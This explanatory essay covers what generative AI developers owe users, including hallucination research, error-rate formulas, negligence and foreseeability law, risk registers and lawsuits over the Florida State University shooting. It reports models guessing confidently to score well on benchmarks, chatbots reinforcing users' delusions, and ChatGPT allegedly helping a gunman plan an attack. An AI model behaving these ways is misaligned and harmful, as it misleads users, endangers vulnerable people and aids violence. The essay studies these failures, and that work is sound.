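# What Developers of Generative AI Owe Their Users: Disclosing Limits, Preventing Foreseeable Harm and Answering for the Rest

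## Who owes what to the user of a generative AI system

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. It uses a model, a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts by training on huge amounts of existing material until the output resembles that material. The best-known products are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Hundreds of millions of people ask them questions every week about homework, taxes, marriages and medicines. Some wrong answers harm people. What the companies owe those people depends partly on law and partly on what each company promised, and some of it is still in dispute.

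### How a model produces an answer

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to improve its predictions. During post-training, the developer rewards some kinds of answers over others, often based on ratings by human judges.

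This procedure doesn't check an answer against the world unless the product adds a web search or some other source, so an answer can be fluent and false. A model learns grammar and spelling almost perfectly because their patterns recur millions of times, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In the field, a hallucination is a false or invented statement that a system presents as fact.

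The paper also derives a lower bound on such errors. Imagine the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Whatever makes the sorting hard therefore makes the writing hard too, and roughly

share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of errors in sorting

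after two corrections. One is the ratio of valid to invalid statements, which is tiny for birthdays, since every right date has 364 wrong ones beside it. The other measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that this is small after pretraining. For people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, a sorter can hardly beat a coin toss, and the bound climbs towards 100%. A related result is easier to picture. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text itself contains no mistakes.

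Post-training could repair much of this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know", but the way developers score models discourages that answer. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human judges also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

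OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much the developer's choices matter. On a test of factual questions, the company's o4-mini model was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined to answer 1%. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined 52%. The two models, both now old, were right about equally often, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers.

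*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and infers that the practical goal is to manage and disclose hallucinations. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer, which would include a refusal, while OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods. A model that declined every difficult question would be free of hallucination under OpenAI's definition, but it would be of little use. A useful product will therefore go on making some errors, and its developer will have limits to disclose. Because the developer also has considerable control over how many errors there are, the fact that all models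 hallucinate is a poor excuse.

### One model, several products

Users rarely use a model on its own. The company running the product controls several layers between the prompt and the answer: hidden standing instructions (the system prompt), web search, memory of earlier conversations, filters, and rules that route a question to one model or another. Other companies can add their own layers to the same model through a developer interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers.

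The layers that a chat product adds to a model change its answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat products and through the API. The chat products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse in the chat product. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the API requests barely changed the accuracy gap. The developers do not reveal exactly which model version each route uses, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves.

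The differences can be larger on safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran long conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, with more harmful behaviour in the chat product. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the sample was only fourteen conversations for each combination of model and route. It matters more that the same API model's behaviour had reversed when the researchers tested it again two months later. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found a similar split in Grok 4.1 Fast, which gave a pseudo-scientific claim a steady score of about 75 through the API and zero on the web.

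A product that a company builds on a developer's API may behave differently from the developer's own chatbot, so the company cannot assume that the two will match, and the developer cannot rely on its own tests to describe what the company's customers will see.

### Developer, deployer and user

A generative AI system involves three parties. The developer trains the model and supplies it. The deployer offers people a service built on a model, either its own or another company's. The user asks the service questions and bears the consequences of its answers. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

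Documents use different names for the parties involved. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, calls companies that build on its API "operators". The European Union's AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider" and anyone who uses an AI system professionally a "deployer". Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds fine-tuners, who train an existing model further, and integrators, who embed a model in a finished product. Under the Act, an integrator is the provider of that product and has a provider's duties, which may surprise a company that considers itself only a customer.

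A pharmacy's AI assistant can show why the distinctions matter. Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026) reported in July that the American pharmacy chain would test an AI assistant with a small group of customers. CVS Health says the assistant uses Google's Gemini models, among other technology. The following case is invented and does not concern CVS.

A pharmacy builds a chatbot on another company's model. A father asks it how much fever medicine to give a child who weighs eleven kilos. The model confuses two strengths of the same liquid and confidently recommends too high a dose, and the child ends up in hospital.

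Suppose the developer's own tests had revealed the confusion and the developer kept quiet. The pharmacy then had little reason to look for this fault, and the developer could easily have disclosed it. If the developer had instead described the fault in its documentation and the pharmacy launched anyway, with no pharmacist checking doses, most of the blame moves to the pharmacy. Or perhaps neither company knew at launch, but the pharmacy received complaints about odd doses for months. Only the pharmacy could see those complaints, and by not reporting them it also kept the developer from protecting everyone else who used the model. Another possibility is that the model was fine and the pharmacy had loaded an outdated leaflet, which the developer never saw, into the chatbot.

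The power to fix the problem is also divided. Only the developer can retrain the model, but the pharmacy can take cruder steps that work the same day, such as sending every question about doses to a pharmacist. It can also have a second model check the first, as Amazon has described doing in its own pharmacy. Teichmann argues that responsibility should grow with control, and that duties belong with whoever can reasonably foresee a harm and prevent it. The father controls almost nothing. He could have read the label on the bottle, and a warning might have prompted him to, but he had no access to the test results or the complaints.

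Developers try to settle who owes what by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, requires a qualified person to review advice on medication, including doses, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The recipient must also be told that AI produced the advice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The invented chatbot would break Anthropic's terms and probably OpenAI's.

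Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for developers to shift liability. They may well shift it between the two companies, but the father never agreed to their contract. A rule that the developer never enforces is also weak evidence that it took care.

### Where the duties come from

Some duties come from statutes and regulators' rules. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An authority can fine a developer for breaking such a rule even if no user is harmed. Obeying the rule does not necessarily protect the developer from an injured person's claim.

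That claim rests on general consumer and injury law, which is far older than AI and mostly applies after something has gone wrong. Four terms recur in this law.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the company owed them care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused the injury by doing so. In the pharmacy case, the argument would be about what each company knew about the confused doses and what it did next.

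Under strict liability, a company can be liable for harm caused by its product even if it was careful. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A product has a design defect when it poses a danger that a reasonable, safer design would have avoided. A safer design for the pharmacy's chatbot might never state a dose for a child and instead pass the question to a pharmacist.

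A maker can be liable for failure to warn if it did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about, even if the product was well designed. The injured person usually has to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened.

These categories overlap, because a bad design or a missing warning can support a claim in negligence, strict liability or both. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's alert, describes a complaint against OpenAI that pleads defective design and failure to warn in both negligence and strict liability, along with unfair competition. The alert calls the theories untested.

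The remaining source of duty is a company's own public statements. OpenAI says, "We publish what our systems can and can't do". Askell and Carlsmith commit Anthropic to openness about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for example in its system cards. Developers publish these documents with a model to report tests, limitations and safeguards. Even where no statute requires such statements, consumer law in the United States and many other countries forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that matter to their decisions. A regulator, or in many places a customer, can sue a company that does so.

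A specific promise is easier to check than a vague one. An investigator could compare the limits that OpenAI measured with the limits it published, but "We build with safety first", from the same page, is probably too vague for anyone to prove false. This creates an awkward incentive for companies to promise nothing, an option that mandatory disclosure takes away.

### A chatbot with one million weekly users

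Error rates are hard to judge until they are converted into numbers of people. Suppose a company runs a general chatbot on a model it developed, and the chatbot has one million weekly users. That is small by current standards, since Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Lumistry's *Embracing the Future* (2026), a vendor's article for pharmacists, cites an OpenAI figure of 230 million people asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, or about a quarter of its users.

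With the same mix, the hypothetical chatbot receives health questions from some 250,000 people a week. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of them gets an answer that would injure somebody who followed it, that is 250 people a week, or 13,000 cases a year. A tester who tried a hundred health questions would probably not see such an answer. The developer can expect some users to get one every week, though it cannot predict which users.

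That developer has to do its tasks in order, because each depends on the ones before it. It first decides which harms a reasonable company would expect from ordinary use and predictable misuse, and then measures how often the system goes wrong in those areas. It can then use the results to document the limits for regulators and for business customers like the pharmacy, and to warn users in words they will notice. Some people will ignore any warning, so the developer also screens prompts and answers with automated checks, and takes further precautions for children and people in crisis. Sooner or later something goes wrong that nobody predicted, and the developer has to find out, limit the damage and repair the system. If a user has been hurt by then, the rules on who pays differ between the United States, the European Union and China.

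## Deciding which harms are foreseeable

The developer of the chatbot with one million weekly users cannot prevent every harm, and the law does not require it to. Its duties mostly concern harms it should have foreseen. It has to decide which harms those are, and a court may later judge whether it decided reasonably.

### The legal tests

Negligence law requires a company to guard against the general kind of harm that a reasonable company would expect, but not to predict the particular event. In the pharmacy case, nobody could have predicted the particular father, child or day, but it is enough that a reasonable developer would have expected some parent to ask for a child's dose and get a wrong one.

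Much then depends on how broadly a lawyer describes the harm. Every injury was foreseeable if the harm is "a user gets hurt after reading an answer", but hardly any was if it is "a father giving medicine to an eleven-kilo child confuses two strengths of the same syrup". Courts aim for a description between these extremes, but they have no formula for finding it.

Foreseeing a harm does not settle what to do about it. A well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats a company as careless if it skips a precaution when

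B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury without it and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom put real figures into the formula, but it explains why even a rare harm can call for a precaution if the harm is grave and the precaution cheap.

Product liability also covers predictable misuse. A chair maker, for example, has to expect that people will stand on its chairs, not just sit on them. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would write the same idea into federal law for AI. Rinkerman (2026) reports in *Is Your AI a “Guilty Party” in Civil and Criminal Cases?* that one of the bill's provisions would make a developer liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

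The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from its interaction with other software, including other AI (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act uses the phrase mainly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, so for an ordinary chatbot the definition is more a benchmark than a duty.

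White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not explain whose intention counts, or whether anyone has to state it in advance. The first complaint seems overstated, because the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A general chatbot raises a harder problem because it is meant to answer almost anything. If a company advertises its chatbot as a source of help with health questions, it would struggle to argue that asking about fever medicine is misuse.

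### Building a register of harms

A developer can apply these tests by keeping a register of harms, which lists each harm considered, the evidence for it, what the developer decided and when.

The developer first identifies who will use the chatbot, including people its marketing would leave out, such as children who claim to be older; people who are ill, grieving, drunk or manic; people writing in a second language; and people who want to hurt somebody. The developer then writes down what each group is likely to do with the chatbot, including uses it doesn't advertise.

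Then it collects evidence. It can run its own tests before launch, but they only find problems that a tester thought to look for. Complaints come from people who noticed something wrong. A parent may complain about an odd dose, but someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms is probably pleased with it. Usage data show what people do, including things they would never report. Published research and incidents at other companies cost almost nothing to collect, so a developer would struggle to justify ignoring them.

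Using this evidence, the developer rates each harm for likelihood and severity separately. A single combined score can hide a rare but fatal harm among many common nuisances. Expressing likelihood as the number of people affected per week helps, because "unlikely" means different things to an engineer and a lawyer.

Finally, the developer records its decision, the reasons, the options it rejected and the name of whoever decided. It also records what would reopen the decision, in terms concrete enough that a stranger could tell whether it had happened, such as "three reports of a wrong dose within a month" rather than "we will monitor the situation." A new model version, a new group of users or an injury involving a competitor's product should normally reopen the decision too.

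### Three harms in one register

The figures below are invented, but they show the kind of reasoning that a register should contain.

Take the wrong medicine dose first. Of the 250,000 people who ask the hypothetical chatbot about health each week, suppose that 10,000 ask about a dose. The model gives a dangerous answer to one in 500 of them, and one in ten of those people acts on it without checking the label:

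10,000 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 2 people a week

That is about a hundred a year, and some of them could die. The least certain estimate is the fraction of users who act on the answer, because the developer can measure how often its model is wrong but cannot see what users do with the answer. If half of them acted on it, the total would be ten people a week. The developer should act on either figure, since it can easily have the chatbot refuse to state a child's dose and refer the parent to a pharmacist.

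Reinforcement of a delusion is harder to estimate. For example, a user may believe that the neighbours are sending him signals, and over several weeks the chatbot's replies come to support this belief. A tester may not mark any single reply as dangerous, so tests made of separate questions can miss the harm. The developer still cannot call it unforeseeable, because Kirgis and colleagues have observed such behaviour with simulated users. Suppose one in 2,000 weekly users, or 500 people, is in a vulnerable state. Nobody knows how many of them the chatbot would make worse, so the register should record that number as unknown, not zero.

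Users can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even when its answers are correct. A dependent user might talk to it for hours every day, sleep less and stop seeing friends. Heavy use alone does not prove harm, since a housebound person may benefit from the companionship. The developer needs to look for other signs, such as conversations that run through the night or users who write that they have nobody else. Somebody outside the product team should rate this harm, because the developer's most dependent users may also be its most loyal customers, which gives it a conflict of interest.

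| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Decision | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine dose | About 2 people a week act on a dangerous answer | Up to death | State no doses for children; refer parents to a pharmacist | The model changes, or three users report odd doses within a month |
| Reinforced delusion | Unknown; perhaps 500 vulnerable users a week | Up to death | Test long conversations before launch; direct users to human help | One credible report arrives, or the chatbot gains a longer memory |
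| Emotional dependence | Probably common in mild forms | Usually moderate and slow | Study heavy use; review after three months | Heavy users report losing sleep or friends, or research finds lasting harm |

### What developers' documents leave out

None of these three entries involves a user who wants to hurt somebody else. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that developers often leave that user out. They collected about 460,000 model cards, short documents that describe a model, from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They compared the risks in those cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, and with 967 risks that researchers had described.

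Malicious use made up 22% of the recorded incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. Most of those incidents were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Privacy and security made up 8% of incidents and 3% of mentions. Developers wrote far more about the problems they meet while testing a model, which are biased or toxic output (44% of mentions, 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% of mentions, 24% of incidents).

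Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substance, mostly because developers had left the template blank. Some of the remaining entries were too vague to act on, such as a warning that a model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry state at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

The study does not show that the system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic have the same gaps, because anyone can post a model on Hugging Face and the cards date from July 2024. The incidents involve every kind of AI, not just generative AI, and include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. They also come from news reports, and journalists notice a deepfake of a politician sooner than a teenager who has gradually stopped seeing friends. Overreliance and loss of human agency made up only 2% of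 the incidents. A developer that built its register from the database alone would be right to add fraud, but it might also remove emotional dependence by mistake.

A better method is to use each source to correct the others. The hypothetical developer should now add at least two entries, one for users who write scams with its chatbot and one for users who plan violence with it. Its usage policy probably forbids both already. A ban is strong evidence that the company foresaw the use, so the lack of a matching entry in the register would be hard to explain in court.

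### When a possible harm becomes a known one

Before launch, a wrong dose is only a possibility. Once the developer finds one dangerous answer in 500 in its own tests, it knows of the danger and has measured how often it occurred. When the first parents complain, it also knows that people are relying on the answers. Each step makes it harder for the developer to claim it was unaware or to defend staying silent.

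An injured person's lawyers can often obtain this material through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that switched its safety features off by default after internal figures showed that visible safeguards reduced engagement. The engineers thought this was a rational trade-off. In court, the same figures would suggest that the company knew of a safer design and rejected it to protect engagement.

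A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to study its product's dangers, because the research can be used as evidence against it. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the boy's mother also sued Google, alleging that its internal reports had revealed defects in the model behind the chatbot and that several employees had researched the dangers. According to Rinkerman, the judge concluded in 2025 that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google knew.

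However, the advice not to look for dangers is mostly bad. Failure to warn also covers dangers that the maker should have known about, so a developer that never tested medicine doses cannot avoid liability by pleading ignorance if a reasonable developer would have tested them. Failing to investigate can even increase the damages. Rinkerman notes that American courts have awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish, where a company knew of an increased risk and failed to study it adequately.

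The company also does not control all the evidence. Users keep their conversations, outside researchers can test the product, and competitors have incidents of their own. A developer that refuses to investigate its own chatbot may be the last to learn what is wrong with it, and loses the chance to fix it.

Much of a company's legal risk comes from knowing about a hazard and doing nothing. Rinkerman cites an American criminal case in which a seller of dehumidifiers failed to tell the safety regulator about problems with the machines. The companies settled for $91 million, and two executives each received more than three years in prison. Rinkerman does not suggest that OpenAI's conduct is comparable. A company that finds a hazard, reports it where the law requires and fixes it is in a far better position.

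These replies do not remove the worry completely, because they work best for harms that a reasonable developer would already suspect. A developer that investigates a harm nobody else has thought of creates evidence against itself, while a competitor that did not investigate may plausibly say that it could not have known. American evidence law addresses a similar problem with repairs. A plaintiff generally cannot use a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, but this protection usually does not extend to the internal study that led to the fix. A law requiring every developer to test would do more, because the company that investigates would no longer be the only one with records.

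### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. State authorities have disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about weapons and about when and where he would find the most people.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and helped him plan the attack. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement quoted in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI told Martin that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

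OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the shooter's plan and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack.

That answer fits some of Joshi's claims better than others. It fits her claim that ChatGPT should have alerted a person that the police might need to investigate, because what OpenAI could have known about Ikner matters a great deal there. It fits less well with her claim that the product's design was defective. News From The States quotes the complaint as calling ChatGPT's replies "the foreseeable result" of a system built to keep users engaged rather than refuse them. For a design claim, it should be enough that OpenAI could expect some user to plan an attack with ChatGPT's help, even if it had never heard of Ikner.

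On that broader question OpenAI's position looks weak, because people have always used new tools for violence and AI companies' own policies forbid it. According to CyberScoop, the complaint also argues that OpenAI's founders started from the premise that such models needed strong guardrails to keep them from threatening humanity. This is weaker evidence, since a general fear about humanity's future is very different from expecting a student to ask when a building is busy.

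OpenAI has two better arguments. Thousands of students who want lunch might ask when the student union is busy, and no sensible design would refuse them all. American courts are also often reluctant to blame a company for someone else's deliberate crime, unless that crime was the danger the company should have guarded against.

What OpenAI "could have known" also depends on whether one considers a single question or the whole conversation. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), filed in July to open another suit over the shooting, alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons in files Ikner had uploaded, explained how to operate them and answered questions about a mass shooting at that particular university. If this is accurate, OpenAI could have learned much more from the questions together than from any one of them. All of them passed through its computers, so the dispute is partly about whether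 a reasonable company would have had a system that detected the warning signs. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations and show that acting on those signs would have stopped the attack.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the latest known step in Joshi's case. Replying to OpenAI's free-speech defence, she told the court that the First Amendment, the American constitutional protection of speech, does not protect the company from her suit. That defence is separate from foreseeability, because a court could find the harm foreseeable and still hold that the law protects ChatGPT's answers.

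A survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026 and filed a wider civil suit in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings. A federal judge has since returned that suit to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Whatever the courts decide about the 2025 shooting, a developer launching a chatbot now has read about it and would find it very hard to call this kind of harm unforeseeable.

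### Hindsight and dated records

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. It matters in these cases because jurors always know the outcome. Ulmer and colleagues, who write from the defence side, warn that jurors "substitute hindsight for engineering judgement" once a lawyer has presented the harm as preventable.

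Suppose that in one week 5,000 users of the hypothetical chatbot ask about guns, and fifty of them also ask when some public place is busiest. Those fifty include novelists, security guards, worried parents and perhaps one person who means to kill. If that person attacked, a jury would read only that conversation, and every line would look like a warning. But the developer would have had fifty such conversations at the time, without knowing which, if any, would lead to violence.

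A dated risk register helps because it records what the developer believed before any harm occurred. If the entry on violence shows that the company estimated the risk in March, tested two safeguards in April and chose one for stated reasons, a juror can judge that decision on the information available in April. A memo written after a shooting is much weaker evidence, because its author is as prone to hindsight bias as the jury and has an obvious motive to defend the decision.

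To be useful in this way, the register needs probability estimates and a complete history. The developer should keep old versions and the entries for harms it judged too unlikely to act on. If it gave each of a hundred unrelated harms a 1% chance of happening within a year, and one of them happened, a lawyer would ask why the developer ignored that one. The other ninety-nine entries would be evidence that the estimate was reasonable, but only if the developer had written them down at the time.

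Investigators already ask for this kind of history. According to Rinkerman, Florida's prosecutors, in their criminal investigation, demanded that OpenAI hand over every version of its policies and internal training materials on users' threats to themselves or others since March 2024, with the dates of any changes. Such a record can also hurt the company that kept it. If the register shows that a safety team asked for a safeguard and a manager refused because of the launch date, the jury will have evidence that the company knew about the risk beforehand.

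## Measuring how often the system is wrong

The register's entry on medicine doses relied on an invented rate of one dangerous answer in 500. A real developer has to measure that rate, but a model has no single error rate. The measured rate depends on which questions the testers ask, what total they divide the errors by, how they count refusals, which settings they use and who marks the answers.

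### Two formulas

Suppose testers put the same 100 factual questions to two models. Model A gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and declines to answer 16. Model B gets 45 right and 6 wrong, and declines 49. Two formulas are in common use:

overall error rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions asked

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 24 ÷ 100 = 24% | 6 ÷ 100 = 6% |
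| Guess rate | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 6 ÷ 55 = about 11% |
| Wrong share of the answers it gave | 24 ÷ 84 = about 29% | 6 ÷ 51 = about 12% |

A guess rate of 60% means that model A gave a wrong answer to 60% of the questions it failed to get right and admitted ignorance on the rest. Multiplying the guess rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives its overall error rate, which for model A is 60% × 40% = 24% of all questions. The last row of the table is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have just received.

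Model A gives fifteen more right answers than model B, but also eighteen more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer harms the user less than 15/18, or five sixths, as much as a right answer helps. That may be true for someone who writes pub quizzes and looks up every answer anyway, but it is plainly false for the father asking about fever medicine, who should prefer model B.

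Real models differ in the same way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on their knowledge of people, places and other subjects. Both gave an accurate description 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of its responses and Gemma in almost 59%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. The benchmark's "hallucination rates" are overall error rates, calculated across all responses. Dividing instead by the number of questions each model failed to get right gives guess rates of about 49% and 96%. A buyer comparing "hallucination rates" from two sources needs to check that they use the same denominator.

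Declining to answer also has drawbacks. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would make a chatbot tiresome to use. A refusal protects the father only if he then asks someone better informed. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models direct users to reliable information when they decline to answer.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes guess rates for the leading ones under the name "hallucination rate". The firm's test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model gets no web search or other tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not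 attempted. Partly correct answers do not count as wrong but stay in the denominator, which lowers the guess rate a little.

The first results, from November 2025, show that accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model guesses. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its guess rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its guess rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions.

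Models have since become able to answer more of the questions correctly. The highest accuracy on a September 2026 leaderboard was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Guess rates have moved less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, when both ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest. In November the firm reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. In late October it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

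The gap between 59% and 4% is too large for the different effort settings alone to explain, which suggests that developers have made very different choices about when a model should decline to answer rather than guess. But a lower guess rate does not necessarily mean that a model is wrong less often. A model that could correctly answer 67% of the questions and had a guess rate of 59% would be wrong on about 19% of them. So would a model that could correctly answer only 20% and had a guess rate of 24%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines nearly all the others.

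The results also don't give the error rate for everyday conversations. Jackson and colleagues chose questions only an expert should be able to answer, and used the leading models' results to ensure the set was hard enough. A chatbot with web search would do better on many of these questions. The test is good for comparing how models respond to questions they can't answer correctly, but a developer still needs its own tests to measure how often its system gives users a wrong dose.

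### Why models guess

Most tests give a model no credit for answering "I don't know", so even a wild guess improves its expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests mark answers only as right or wrong and give no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

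A model that always guesses when unsure will score higher on nearly every leaderboard than an otherwise identical model that declines to answer. Developers that train their models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess, and adding one more specialised test of hallucination does little to change that. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still earns a higher score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

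Kalai and colleagues propose to change the marking of the main tests. Each question would state a confidence target *t*, and the marking would follow from it:

right answer: 1 point; "I don't know": 0 points; wrong answer: −*t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A mistake loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at a target of 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Several school and university entrance exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

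At a target of 50%, model A from the example would score 60 − 24 = 36 and model B 45 − 6 = 39. At 90%, model A would score −156 and model B −9, so a user for whom mistakes are that harmful would be better off with no answers from either model. The comparison is slightly unfair, because neither model was given the penalty before answering, and a well-trained model would decline more often when the penalty was higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the target stated in the question. Artificial Analysis's Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a 50% target, but its instructions to the model do not include the penalty.

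The proposal assumes that models can predict to some degree when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, a developer can train a model to use those predictions.

### Questions, wording and severity

A test set should resemble what users ask, including the spelling mistakes and missing details. Pharmacists writing a test question would probably name the exact strength of a medicine, while a worried father might type "how much fever syrup for 11 kilo kid" and leave out the strength. The right response may then be to ask which bottle he has, and many tests have no way to score a clarifying question.

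Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) measured how consistently models answer when the prompt changes and found more than 50% inconsistency on tests such as the medical benchmark Med-HALT. A model could score 80% on two versions of a test and still fail different questions each time. The developer should therefore ask each important question in several ways and record how often any version produces a dangerous answer.

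Settings can change the result as much as wording can. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering. It went through the letters and correctly counted one.

An error rate also counts every mistake equally, so a wrong date for the invention of aspirin matters as much as a wrong dose. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) instead scores medical answers for risky content, such as instructions to take a treatment, claims about when a drug is unsafe, urgent language and mentions of high-risk medicines. Three models that looked similar on the surface had quite different risk profiles. But the method doesn't check whether the advice is medically correct, so "call an ambulance now" raises the risk score even though it may save a life. The method is better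 for choosing which answers a doctor should read first than for deciding which are wrong.

For the register, the developer needs a separate rate for each serious harm. If it knows only that its chatbot is 97% accurate on health questions, it can't tell whether the other 3% of answers misspell drug names or recommend overdoses.

### How many trials a claim needs

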